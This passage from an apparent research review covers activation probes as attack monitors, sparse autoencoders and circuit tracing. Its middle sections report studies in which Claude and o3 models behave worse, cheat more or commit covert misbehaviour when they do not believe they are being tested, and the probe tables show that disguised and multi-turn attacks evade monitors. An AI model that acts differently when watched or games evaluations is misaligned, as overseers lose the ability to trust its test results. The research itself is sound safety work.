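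| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
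| Rolling attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The overall error covers nine test sets and weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but on very long prompts it spread its weight over too many tokens. Training it on long prompts fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory.

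The rolling attention probe, which the team selected for further tests, largely avoids this problem. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so a short attack stands out however much code surrounds it, and one odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm. The team trained this probe only on short prompts.

An automated search with Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to improve programs, tried about 2,500 probe designs and found one with an overall error of 2.53%. The choice of design affected the error far more than the random start did. Picking the best of 100 random starts typically reduced the error by 0.3 percentage points, while the best design's error was 3.9 points lower than the average-score probe's.

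Kramár and colleagues' full results don't quite support their claim that their selected probe performs better than language models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro had lower overall errors than the probe, at 2.04% and 2.21%, and only Flash-Lite did worse, at 3.71%. The probe comes close to the larger models and costs a tiny fraction as much to run.

Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the best results. The probe clears requests with very low scores and flags those with very high ones, and Gemini classifies the rest. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

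Probes still miss many deliberately disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42.46% of them. It also missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 13.51% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The linear probe that used the highest moving average missed only 5.41% of these multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about security.

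Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that moving-average design in 2025 to monitor Claude with little compute. Their 2026 system, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses probes that read every layer, and they describe it as production-grade. Kramár and colleagues did not compare their probes with that system.

### Claude's unspoken awareness of tests

Safety tests are less informative if a model detects them and behaves better as a result. Researchers can search its reasoning for statements such as "this looks like a test", but the model may detect a test without mentioning it.

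Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in automated audits of Mythos Preview, in which another model plays out risky situations with Claude. It removed transcripts that told Claude about the test, then used an activation verbaliser, a model that describes activations in ordinary language, just before each of Claude's turns. 83.0% of turns showed no sign of awareness, written or internal, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness in some form. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) splits that 7.6% into 6.5% unspoken and 0.8% spoken; the remaining 0.3% presumably showed both.

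Apollo Research attributes these figures to both the verbaliser and probes built from contrasting prompts, but Anthropic's rates come from the verbaliser. Anthropic's probe was "somewhat noisy" and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Nobody has true labels to show which was right.

Sometimes both instruments clearly flagged the same transcript. In one such transcript, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on a fictional darknet market and refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium. Its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser's output described the session as a safety evaluation.

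As a control, Anthropic applied the verbaliser to about 2,700 turns of real coding work by its own staff and found signs of test awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. False alarms are therefore rare in routine work, but they could be more common in real high-stakes situations, which look more like tests.

### Steering Claude away from that awareness

The more important question is whether Claude would behave worse if it did not believe it was being tested. Tim Hua, who ran similar experiments on open models, discusses Anthropic's first attempts to answer this in *Tim Hua's Shortform*. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering against test-related directions reduced the model's remarks about being tested and sometimes increased misaligned behaviour. *Balancing rigor and utility* reports one such increase, from 0% to 8%.

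The same kind of steering had little effect on misbehaviour in Opus 4.5. Anthropic had stopped training on artificial temptations that resembled its tests, and Hua guesses that this model's good behaviour depended less on the thought of being tested.

For Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic made four vectors from contrasting prompts and subtracted them from the model's activations at every layer. It set the strength at a tenth of the typical activation size in the middle layer, about the most it could use before outputs started to degenerate. It made random control vectors from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

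Only the vector contrasting testing with conversation had a clear effect. Steering with it moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits, to above the normal rate of Opus 4.5 but below that of Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase was in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, misbehaviour stayed near zero, as did sycophancy and cooperation in deceiving users. Steering didn't improve scores on biology questions, so there was no sign that the model had been holding back on them.

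Inhibiting any of three vectors in an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The vectors represented being tested, being monitored, and acting differently when observed. Cooperation with misuse rose the most, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that the effect on deception was somewhat larger in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, but still modest.

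Anthropic offers two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. Claude may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in the tests. Alternatively, Claude may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in which case the same thought would also guard against misuse in real use. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the direction is active during real attempts at misuse. The coding transcripts can't be used for this because they come from routine work.

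It is also unclear how much awareness the steering removed. In the blackmail test, Anthropic used an activation oracle, a separate model that describes activations, on 50 random tokens per transcript. Steering nearly eliminated written remarks about testing, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common. The oracle results probably overstate unspoken awareness, since a transcript counted as aware if just one of the 50 readings was positive. If the oracle gave a false positive on 2% of tokens, and these errors were independent, $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%, of transcripts would count as aware even if none were.

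A commenter on Hua's post raises a related concern that steering might make a model less likely to mention the test while its belief that it is being tested still affects its choices. Hua expects spoken and unspoken awareness to fall together when the vector comes from contrasting prompts, and has some evidence that steering can work. Hua's team trained models to behave differently in tests and in deployment, so it knew what the hidden behaviour was, and steering made the models show that behaviour during tests.

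Apollo Research and OpenAI got a larger effect by editing the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. Removing passages about being evaluated raised covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the access that such experiments require.

According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 can largely distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, although the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. For Mythos 5.2, cheema reports that a judge model connected internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These are shares of whole transcripts, so they aren't comparable with the 6.5% of turns in Mythos Preview. A judge's reading of internal signs can't replace an intervention. cheema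 also criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

A small behavioural experiment suggests that the effect may now be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but it is a reason not to assume that steering effects in newer models are as modest as those in early 2026 models.

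### Side effects of steering

A steering vector can change behaviour that seems unrelated to its label. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that steering the model towards calm or other positive emotions made it deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Testing only whether the replies sounded calmer would have missed this. Comparison with random vectors doesn't detect such effects, because it shows only the effect of a disturbance without relevant meaning. The researcher also has to measure behaviours that the vector was never meant to change.

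A company can also steer a commercial model without customers knowing. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system card listed steering vectors among the methods Anthropic might use, without notifying users, to make the model less helpful for building frontier AI. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced this arrangement within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Under the original arrangement, an outsider testing Fable 5 on AI development tasks could have mistaken the effect of a steering vector for a limit of the model.

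## Sparse autoencoders on Claude, GPT-4 and large open models

Unlike probes and steering vectors, sparse autoencoders don't require a researcher to choose a concept in advance. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI trained them on commercial models, and researchers have since argued about how useful the resulting features are.

### How an autoencoder splits up an activation

The method assumes that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. It also assumes that models represent more concepts than an activation has dimensions, by using directions nearly at right angles to each other. A sparse autoencoder therefore has many more features than the activation has dimensions.

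Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature $i$ from the activation $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of learned weights, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second half, the decoder, stores a direction $v_i$ for each of the $n$ features and adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths:

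$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, v_i$$

If training only rewarded accurate reconstruction, thousands of features could be active at once and none of them would need to mean anything. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, added a penalty on the strengths, called an L1 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \lVert v_i \rVert$$

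A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. The penalty includes the length of $v_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

The L1 penalty also makes the strengths too small. Suppose one feature with a direction of length 1 is active, and its correct strength is 3. Training then minimises $(3-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 3 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the strength comes out as 2.5 instead of 3.

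OpenAI avoided this with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths, sets the rest to zero and trains on the reconstruction error alone. If the strengths are 4.1, 0.3, 2.6 and 0.2 and $k$ is 2, the autoencoder keeps 4.1 and 2.6 unchanged. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, regardless of how many it needs. A third rule, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold and sets strengths below that threshold to zero.

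### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model in early 2024. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

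Many features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. These "dead" features made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only roughly four times as many working features, about 12 million.

Some of the working features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, though the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responded to many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose.

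To test whether a feature affects the model's output, the team "clamped" it, which means holding its strength at a chosen value $a$ while the model runs. The cleanest way to do this changes only that feature's contribution:

$$x' = x + (a - f_i(x))\, v_i$$

This matters because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues explain, replacing $x$ with the edited reconstruction also removes everything the autoencoder failed to capture. The measured effect then combines the effect of the edit with the effect of that loss.

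When Anthropic's researchers clamped the bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The company then let the public try a version steered this way, which it presented in *Golden Gate Claude*. In another experiment, the researchers clamped a feature for addition while Claude read a short program that multiplied 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the program returned the sum.

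Clamping a feature far above its normal range shows how its direction can affect the model, but the model may not use the direction that way in ordinary text. Switching features off when they are active at their normal strength is better evidence of how the model normally uses them. For the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the two features that most favoured "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

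### GPT-4

Two weeks after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which describes an autoencoder with 16 million features. The team trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of its features were dead. To keep that share low, the team started each feature's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction and added a second training objective, in which dead features had to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

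The team then ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activation at that layer. GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a common alternative measure, the share of the damage from setting the activations to zero that the reconstruction avoids. Setting a whole layer of the residual stream to zero ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure.

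GPT-4's predictions therefore depend heavily on what the autoencoder misses. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) also reports that many of the autoencoder's features were hard to interpret, because they had no clear pattern or were also active on text unrelated to their usual concept.

### What a larger dictionary buys

Gao and colleagues trained many autoencoders on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their reconstruction errors. With $n$ features, of which $k$ are active on each token, the share of variance left unexplained is approximately

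$$L(n,k) = e^{\,-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln n \,-\, 0.042\ln k \ln n} + e^{\,-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on $n$, so it is a floor that no number of features can get below. The formula gives these values:

| Active features per token | 131,000 features | 16.8 million features | Unlimited features |
|---|---|---|---|
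| 32 | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |

Making the dictionary 128 times larger removes only about a third of the error. The researchers did not expect a limit on how far the error would fall. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress.

Larger dictionaries also need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before the error stopped falling grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of features. Computation grows with the number of features times the number of tokens, so it grew roughly as $n^{1.65}$. Ten times as many features therefore need about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times the computation. Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern on Claude. As available computation increased, it was best to increase both the number of features and the amount of training, with the number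 of features growing slightly faster.

When Gao and colleagues compared GPT-4-family models of different sizes at the same $k$, the larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error by less. OpenAI estimated that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. If the trend for GPT-4 continued, going from 16.8 million features to one billion would take about 850 times the computation.

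### A dictionary larger than the model

Each feature needs one list of encoder weights and one decoder direction, both as long as the activation. For an activation with $d$ numbers, an autoencoder therefore has about $2nd$ parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, has a width of 16,384. An autoencoder the size of OpenAI's, with $2^{24}$ or about 16.8 million features, would have

$$2 \times 16{,}777{,}216 \times 16{,}384 \approx 550 \text{ billion}$$

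parameters. That is more than the 405 billion in the model itself, and it covers only one of the model's 126 layers.

Running such an autoencoder takes somewhat less compute than this suggests, because the decoder only processes the few active features. But the encoder has to compute every feature's strength to determine which ones are active. That takes about 275 billion multiplications per token, or two-thirds as many as the whole model needs, whereas a linear probe at the same layer needs 16,384.

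An autoencoder with a fixed number of features, like a probe, becomes smaller relative to the model as the model grows. This advantage is hard to use if larger models also contain more concepts, because the autoencoder then needs more features. On Llama 3.1 8B, an autoencoder with 16.8 million features would have 137 billion parameters, 17 times as many as the model. An autoencoder with a billion features on the 405B model would have 33 trillion parameters.

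Researchers can choose a much smaller dictionary. One with 131,000 features would have about 4.3 billion parameters on the 405B model, around 1% of the model's size. But it would leave more of each activation unexplained and would probably contain only fairly common concepts.

### Autoencoders that outsiders can download

Most academic groups can't train hundreds of autoencoders, but they can use published ones. The most complete collection is *Gemma Scope 2*, which Google DeepMind released for its open Gemma 3 models. It covers every layer of all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Each layer has autoencoders with about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and four layers per model also have larger ones, with up to a million features. Every autoencoder has a second version adapted to the chat model.

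The collection also includes some autoencoders retrained from different random starting weights. Outsiders can use these to check whether a feature recurs before they rely on it, since many features in other dictionaries do not recur.

Llama Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has published autoencoders for two much larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and the 671-billion-parameter reasoning model DeepSeek R1, but only for one layer of each.

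An outsider can use these files to see which features are active on a prompt, switch them on or off, and compare them with probes. To find or steer behavioural traits, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the 262,000-feature dictionaries with 30 to 60 active features per token. The public website Neuronpedia provides automatically written labels for many features, so some of this work requires no programming. None of these autoencoders work on Claude or GPT-6, and the models they cover are much weaker than current frontier models.

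Steering an open model in the style of Golden Gate Claude is harder than the original demonstration suggests. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt with a Llama model and an Eiffel Tower feature. The best steering strength was about half the size of a typical activation, but only a narrow range of strengths worked, and it was hard to find a single strength that suited all prompts. Clamping the feature worked better than adding a fixed amount, and steering several Eiffel Tower features at once was barely better than steering one.

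The labels need checking as well. Templeton and colleagues showed that Claude's features, when strongly active, usually matched their labels, but they had no good way to measure whether a feature is active whenever its concept appears. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this for Gemma 3 27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, so a researcher can change the script without changing the words.

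Karne selected features that had labels describing a meaning and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features were inactive on the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as on an English rewording. Failures were up to 1.35 times as common in Cyrillic as in Latin script. An auditor who relied on a feature labelled "deception" could therefore miss deception in a less common language, and the label would not show that the feature can fail there.

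### Weaker than probes on known concepts

The strongest criticism came from Google DeepMind's own interpretability team. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training examples. Linear probes did better, although the test should have favoured the autoencoders. A probe can learn accidental patterns in its training set, whereas a feature that really represents harmful intent should also work on new kinds of prompt. The team then reduced its basic research on autoencoders.

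In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison, with 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B. They trained one set of classifiers on autoencoder features and another directly on activations. They also tested conditions that might favor autoencoders, such as few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. On average, the classifiers trained on features did worse in every condition. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team recalls that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once it found a strong simple method to compare them with.

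This happens because the features are computed from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks, and the imperfect reconstruction shows that they lose some. Autoencoders could still do better if they made the relevant information easier to find from a few examples, but Kantamneni and colleagues tested this and found no such benefit on average.

Results for steering are similar. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a benchmark in which prompting or fine-tuning a model to include a concept worked better than raising the activation of the matching feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test in which Llama 3.1 8B was steered to answer in a chosen language. A vector built from average activations scored 84.5, and one built from autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

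The Claude 3 Sonnet paper had found the opposite in a few case studies, where vectors built from one or a handful of example prompts usually failed to steer the model, while features found with the same prompts succeeded. This limited evidence favours autoencoders when someone needs a direction quickly and has almost no data. A vector built from contrasting prompts is a better choice for a researcher who can write fifty of them.

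### Do good scores mean good features?

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect measures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from a known list of features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Claude 3 Sonnet's autoencoders explained at least 65%, so that figure alone is weak evidence that their features are real.

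However, results from synthetic tests depend heavily on the setup. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic experiment, with only 128 true features, in which TopK autoencoders recovered 98.4% of them with $k$ at 20 but only 23.4% with $k$ at 50. The safest conclusion is that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features. The recovery rate for a real language model could be much higher or lower than 7–9%.

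The standard test suite, SAEBench, also has problems. Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) examined six of its evaluations. In some settings, scores on two of them fell as training went on, which would make an untrained autoencoder look better than a trained one. One of the two switches off the features most closely tied to a concept and checks whether this damages a probe for that concept more than probes for other concepts. The other checks whether switching off features can remove a misleading association from a classifier.

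Chanin also trained four slightly different versions of one design, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the versions with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different version scored best in each round of training. Many published improvements in autoencoder design are about as small as the differences between these versions, so some of them may be due to chance.

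This criticism does not undermine the finding that autoencoders compare poorly with probes, because the evaluation based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks was the most reliable in Chanin's audit.

### When a few huge numbers dominate

Massive activations can also make reconstruction scores misleading. These are extremely large values in a few dimensions of an activation, often on only a few tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten open models, including Llama 3.1 70B, and found that these values caused between 70% and 99.9% of all variance in the middle layers to lie along a single direction.

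An autoencoder that reproduces that direction and little else will therefore explain almost all the variance. If $w$ is the direction's share of the variance, and the autoencoder reproduces the direction nearly perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w}$$

In Qwen 2.5 7B, about 1/890 of the total variance lay outside the dominant direction, where most of the information about the text should be. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

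The dominant direction also distorts rankings of which features matter. A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct it from one feature or from many different combinations, so each training run uses a different set. Switching off one feature in the set unbalances the others and worsens the model's predictions, which makes that feature look important. In the five worst-affected models, an average of about 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no counterpart in a second run, about twice as many as among 50 features picked at random. In Llama 3.1 70B, 38% of the top 50 recurred, which was also below the rate for its whole dictionary.

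Delisle and Tan fixed this problem fairly simply by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred in the affected models. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty mostly avoided the problem without this fix, because the penalty favours features that line up with the direction. This is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic's results, since Anthropic used an L1 penalty. OpenAI used TopK, but it rescaled every activation to the same length before training, which probably reduced the distortion.

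The fix helps with the ranking much more than with the rest of the dictionary. Across all features, only 44–68% recurred even after it.

### Concepts too rare to get a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-feature dictionary. Whether a concept had a feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. As a rule of thumb, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features.

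This is a serious limitation for safety research, because the most worrying behaviours may be rare in ordinary text. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet were also not trained on conversations in the model's chat format, though some of their features were active on such conversations.

The reconstruction can contain information about a concept even when no single feature represents it. For example, features for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" could together identify New York City, even though someone searching for a New York City feature would find nothing. Researchers can improve coverage by training on text chosen to contain a rare concept, as some studies reviewed by Lamsiyah and colleagues did, but they have to know roughly what they are looking for.

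### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues accept most of the negative results but argue that they come from testing autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, the researcher names the concept at the start, and probes and prompts handle named concepts well. Autoencoders have an advantage when the researcher is trying to discover the concept. For example, to learn which concepts in a headline predict how many people click on it, a researcher can train an autoencoder on representations of thousands of headlines, find the features that correlate with high click rates and read their labels.

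In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, the model falsely claimed to have forgotten a word when a user asked it to. Among the features active just before the reply, the researchers found one for inner conflict. When they clamped it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and said it could not forget it. The researchers doubted they would have thought to build a probe for inner conflict beforehand.

However, the division between known and unknown concepts is less clear than this defence suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried autoencoders on discovery tasks, such as finding misleading correlations and badly labelled datasets. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. Language models trained to describe activations in words now offer another way to search for concepts without naming them first.

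Google DeepMind's team has moved away from trying to understand models completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for judging methods on concrete tasks connected to safety. He cites Anthropic's work on test awareness, where simple steering did better than more complex methods. The team still released Gemma Scope 2 after cutting back its own autoencoder research. McDougall and colleagues hope outsiders will work on uses such as debugging strange behaviour, and are less interested in new autoencoder designs.

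Autoencoders' faults matter less when researchers use them for discovery. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, anyone can test this by labeling new headlines, without using the autoencoder again. A wrong hypothesis wastes some time but need not lead to a wrong conclusion. However, this check can't reveal concepts missing from the autoencoder's dictionary. An active deception-related feature gives an auditor a lead to follow up, but finding none says very little about whether the model is deceptive.

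## Tracing circuits and reading neurons in larger models

A probe or an autoencoder feature can show that information is present at one layer, but not how earlier layers produced it or what later layers do with it. Circuit researchers try to trace those steps. Most of their early successes were on models thousands of times smaller than the largest current ones.

### From GPT-2 to Chinchilla

One of the best-known circuits is in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within each layer. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and a final group copies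 the remaining name. With only these heads working normally, GPT-2 small kept 87% of its preference for "Mary" over "John".

The team also found that when they switched off the heads that usually do the copying, backup heads took over much of it. Because of this self-repair, switching off a component no longer shows how much it normally contributes.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, the company's closed 70-billion-parameter model. They chose multiple-choice questions, which smaller versions of Chinchilla answered at close to chance, so they could not have studied a small model instead.

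The established methods carried over to Chinchilla. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can multiply what each head or MLP adds to it by the output vector for "B" to find how much that component directly raised the score of "B". A few dozen of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs accounted for most of the direct effect on the answer. Some of these heads attended to the letter of the correct option and copied it to the output.

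It was harder to explain how those heads find the right letter. On ordinary questions, a small part of each head's internal space was enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that part seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "third option". But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explained only some of what the heads did. The study also didn't examine how Chinchilla works out which answer text is correct, presumably the harder part of answering a question.

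### How an attribution graph works

Heads and MLPs are coarse units, since a single MLP takes part in many unrelated computations. In March 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which break the computation into features instead (*Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". As with the Colosseum and Rome, nobody can tell from the outside whether it retrieves "Texas" first or has memorised a direct link between the two cities.

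The researchers first replace the MLPs with a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a large learned dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time, but it uses them to predict an MLP's output from its input. In Anthropic's version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. Its predictions are imperfect, so the researchers add a correction for the error at each layer and token. On this one prompt, the rebuilt model then has exactly the same activations as Haiku.

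Next, the researchers freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values Haiku computed for this prompt. Attention weights set how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and they normally depend on the activations in a complicated way. Holding the weights and rescaling factors constant makes the path from one feature to the next linear.

They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the linear paths from it to a later feature $t$, then

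$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad \text{input}_t = b_t + \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $b_t$ is a constant and the sum also includes the corrections and the input tokens. Suppose a feature for Texas has strength 4, and its weight to a feature that promotes the output "Austin" is 0.5. It contributes 2.0. If a feature for naming capitals contributes 1.2 and the token "Dallas" contributes 0.8 directly, Texas supplies half of the total of 4.0.

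A complete graph has far too many connections to read, so the researchers prune it. They convert the contributions into shares and add up each node's influence on the answer over all paths, direct and indirect:

$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \dots$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the table of shares, and each higher power adds paths one step longer. If "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to the Texas feature, its influence is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ through Texas and 0.2 directly, or 0.5 in total. The researchers delete nodes and connections with little influence, then group features with similar meanings by hand.

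The pruned graph is a hypothesis about a rebuilt model, so the researchers test it on the real one. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and these combine with features for naming a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so it does use the intermediate step. The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model had both routes.

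### What the graphs leave out

Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, which include Haiku choosing a rhyme before it writes the line, come from that quarter, and even their graphs capture only a fraction of the model's computation. Interpreting one graph took a few hours for a prompt of tens of words, whereas a coding agent can work through hundreds of thousands of tokens in one session.

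The biggest omission from these graphs is why attention heads attend where they do. A graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last token, but not why a head attended to "Dallas". The Chinchilla team got stuck on a question of this kind. Some people are trying to fill the gap on small models. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes replacing every attention and MLP component of GPT-2 with transcoders, including separate ones for the two halves of the calculation that decides where a head attends. These transcoders use about 10 to 20 active features per token.

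When much of the influence on an answer passes through the corrections, the graph doesn't explain that influence. Without the corrections, Anthropic's largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. A transcoder can also compute the right output differently from the MLP it imitates, which is why the interventions matter.

For open models, Neuronpedia (2026) lists a public circuit tracer and the Gemma 3 transcoders that are part of Gemma Scope 2.

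### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a way to read intermediate steps that needs much less compute and no learned dictionary. The technical paper is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the idea for general readers.

The logit lens treats all layers as if they used the same coordinates. They don't, and the Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. For an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the researchers calculate how a small change to it would alter the final-layer activations at that token and at all later tokens $t'$. They then average over token positions and a thousand ordinary prompts:

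$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The result is one square table of numbers per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by this table, rescale the result and apply the output table $W$ as usual:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. If $J_\ell$ left every activation unchanged, this method would be the logit lens.

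Averaging over many prompts removes most effects that are specific to one context. Suppose a direction in the activations stands for Texas. Strengthening it makes "Austin" more likely in the Dallas prompt, and might favour "brisket" in a text about food. Over a thousand prompts these effects mostly average out, leaving a general tendency to mention Texas, so the lens returns "Texas".

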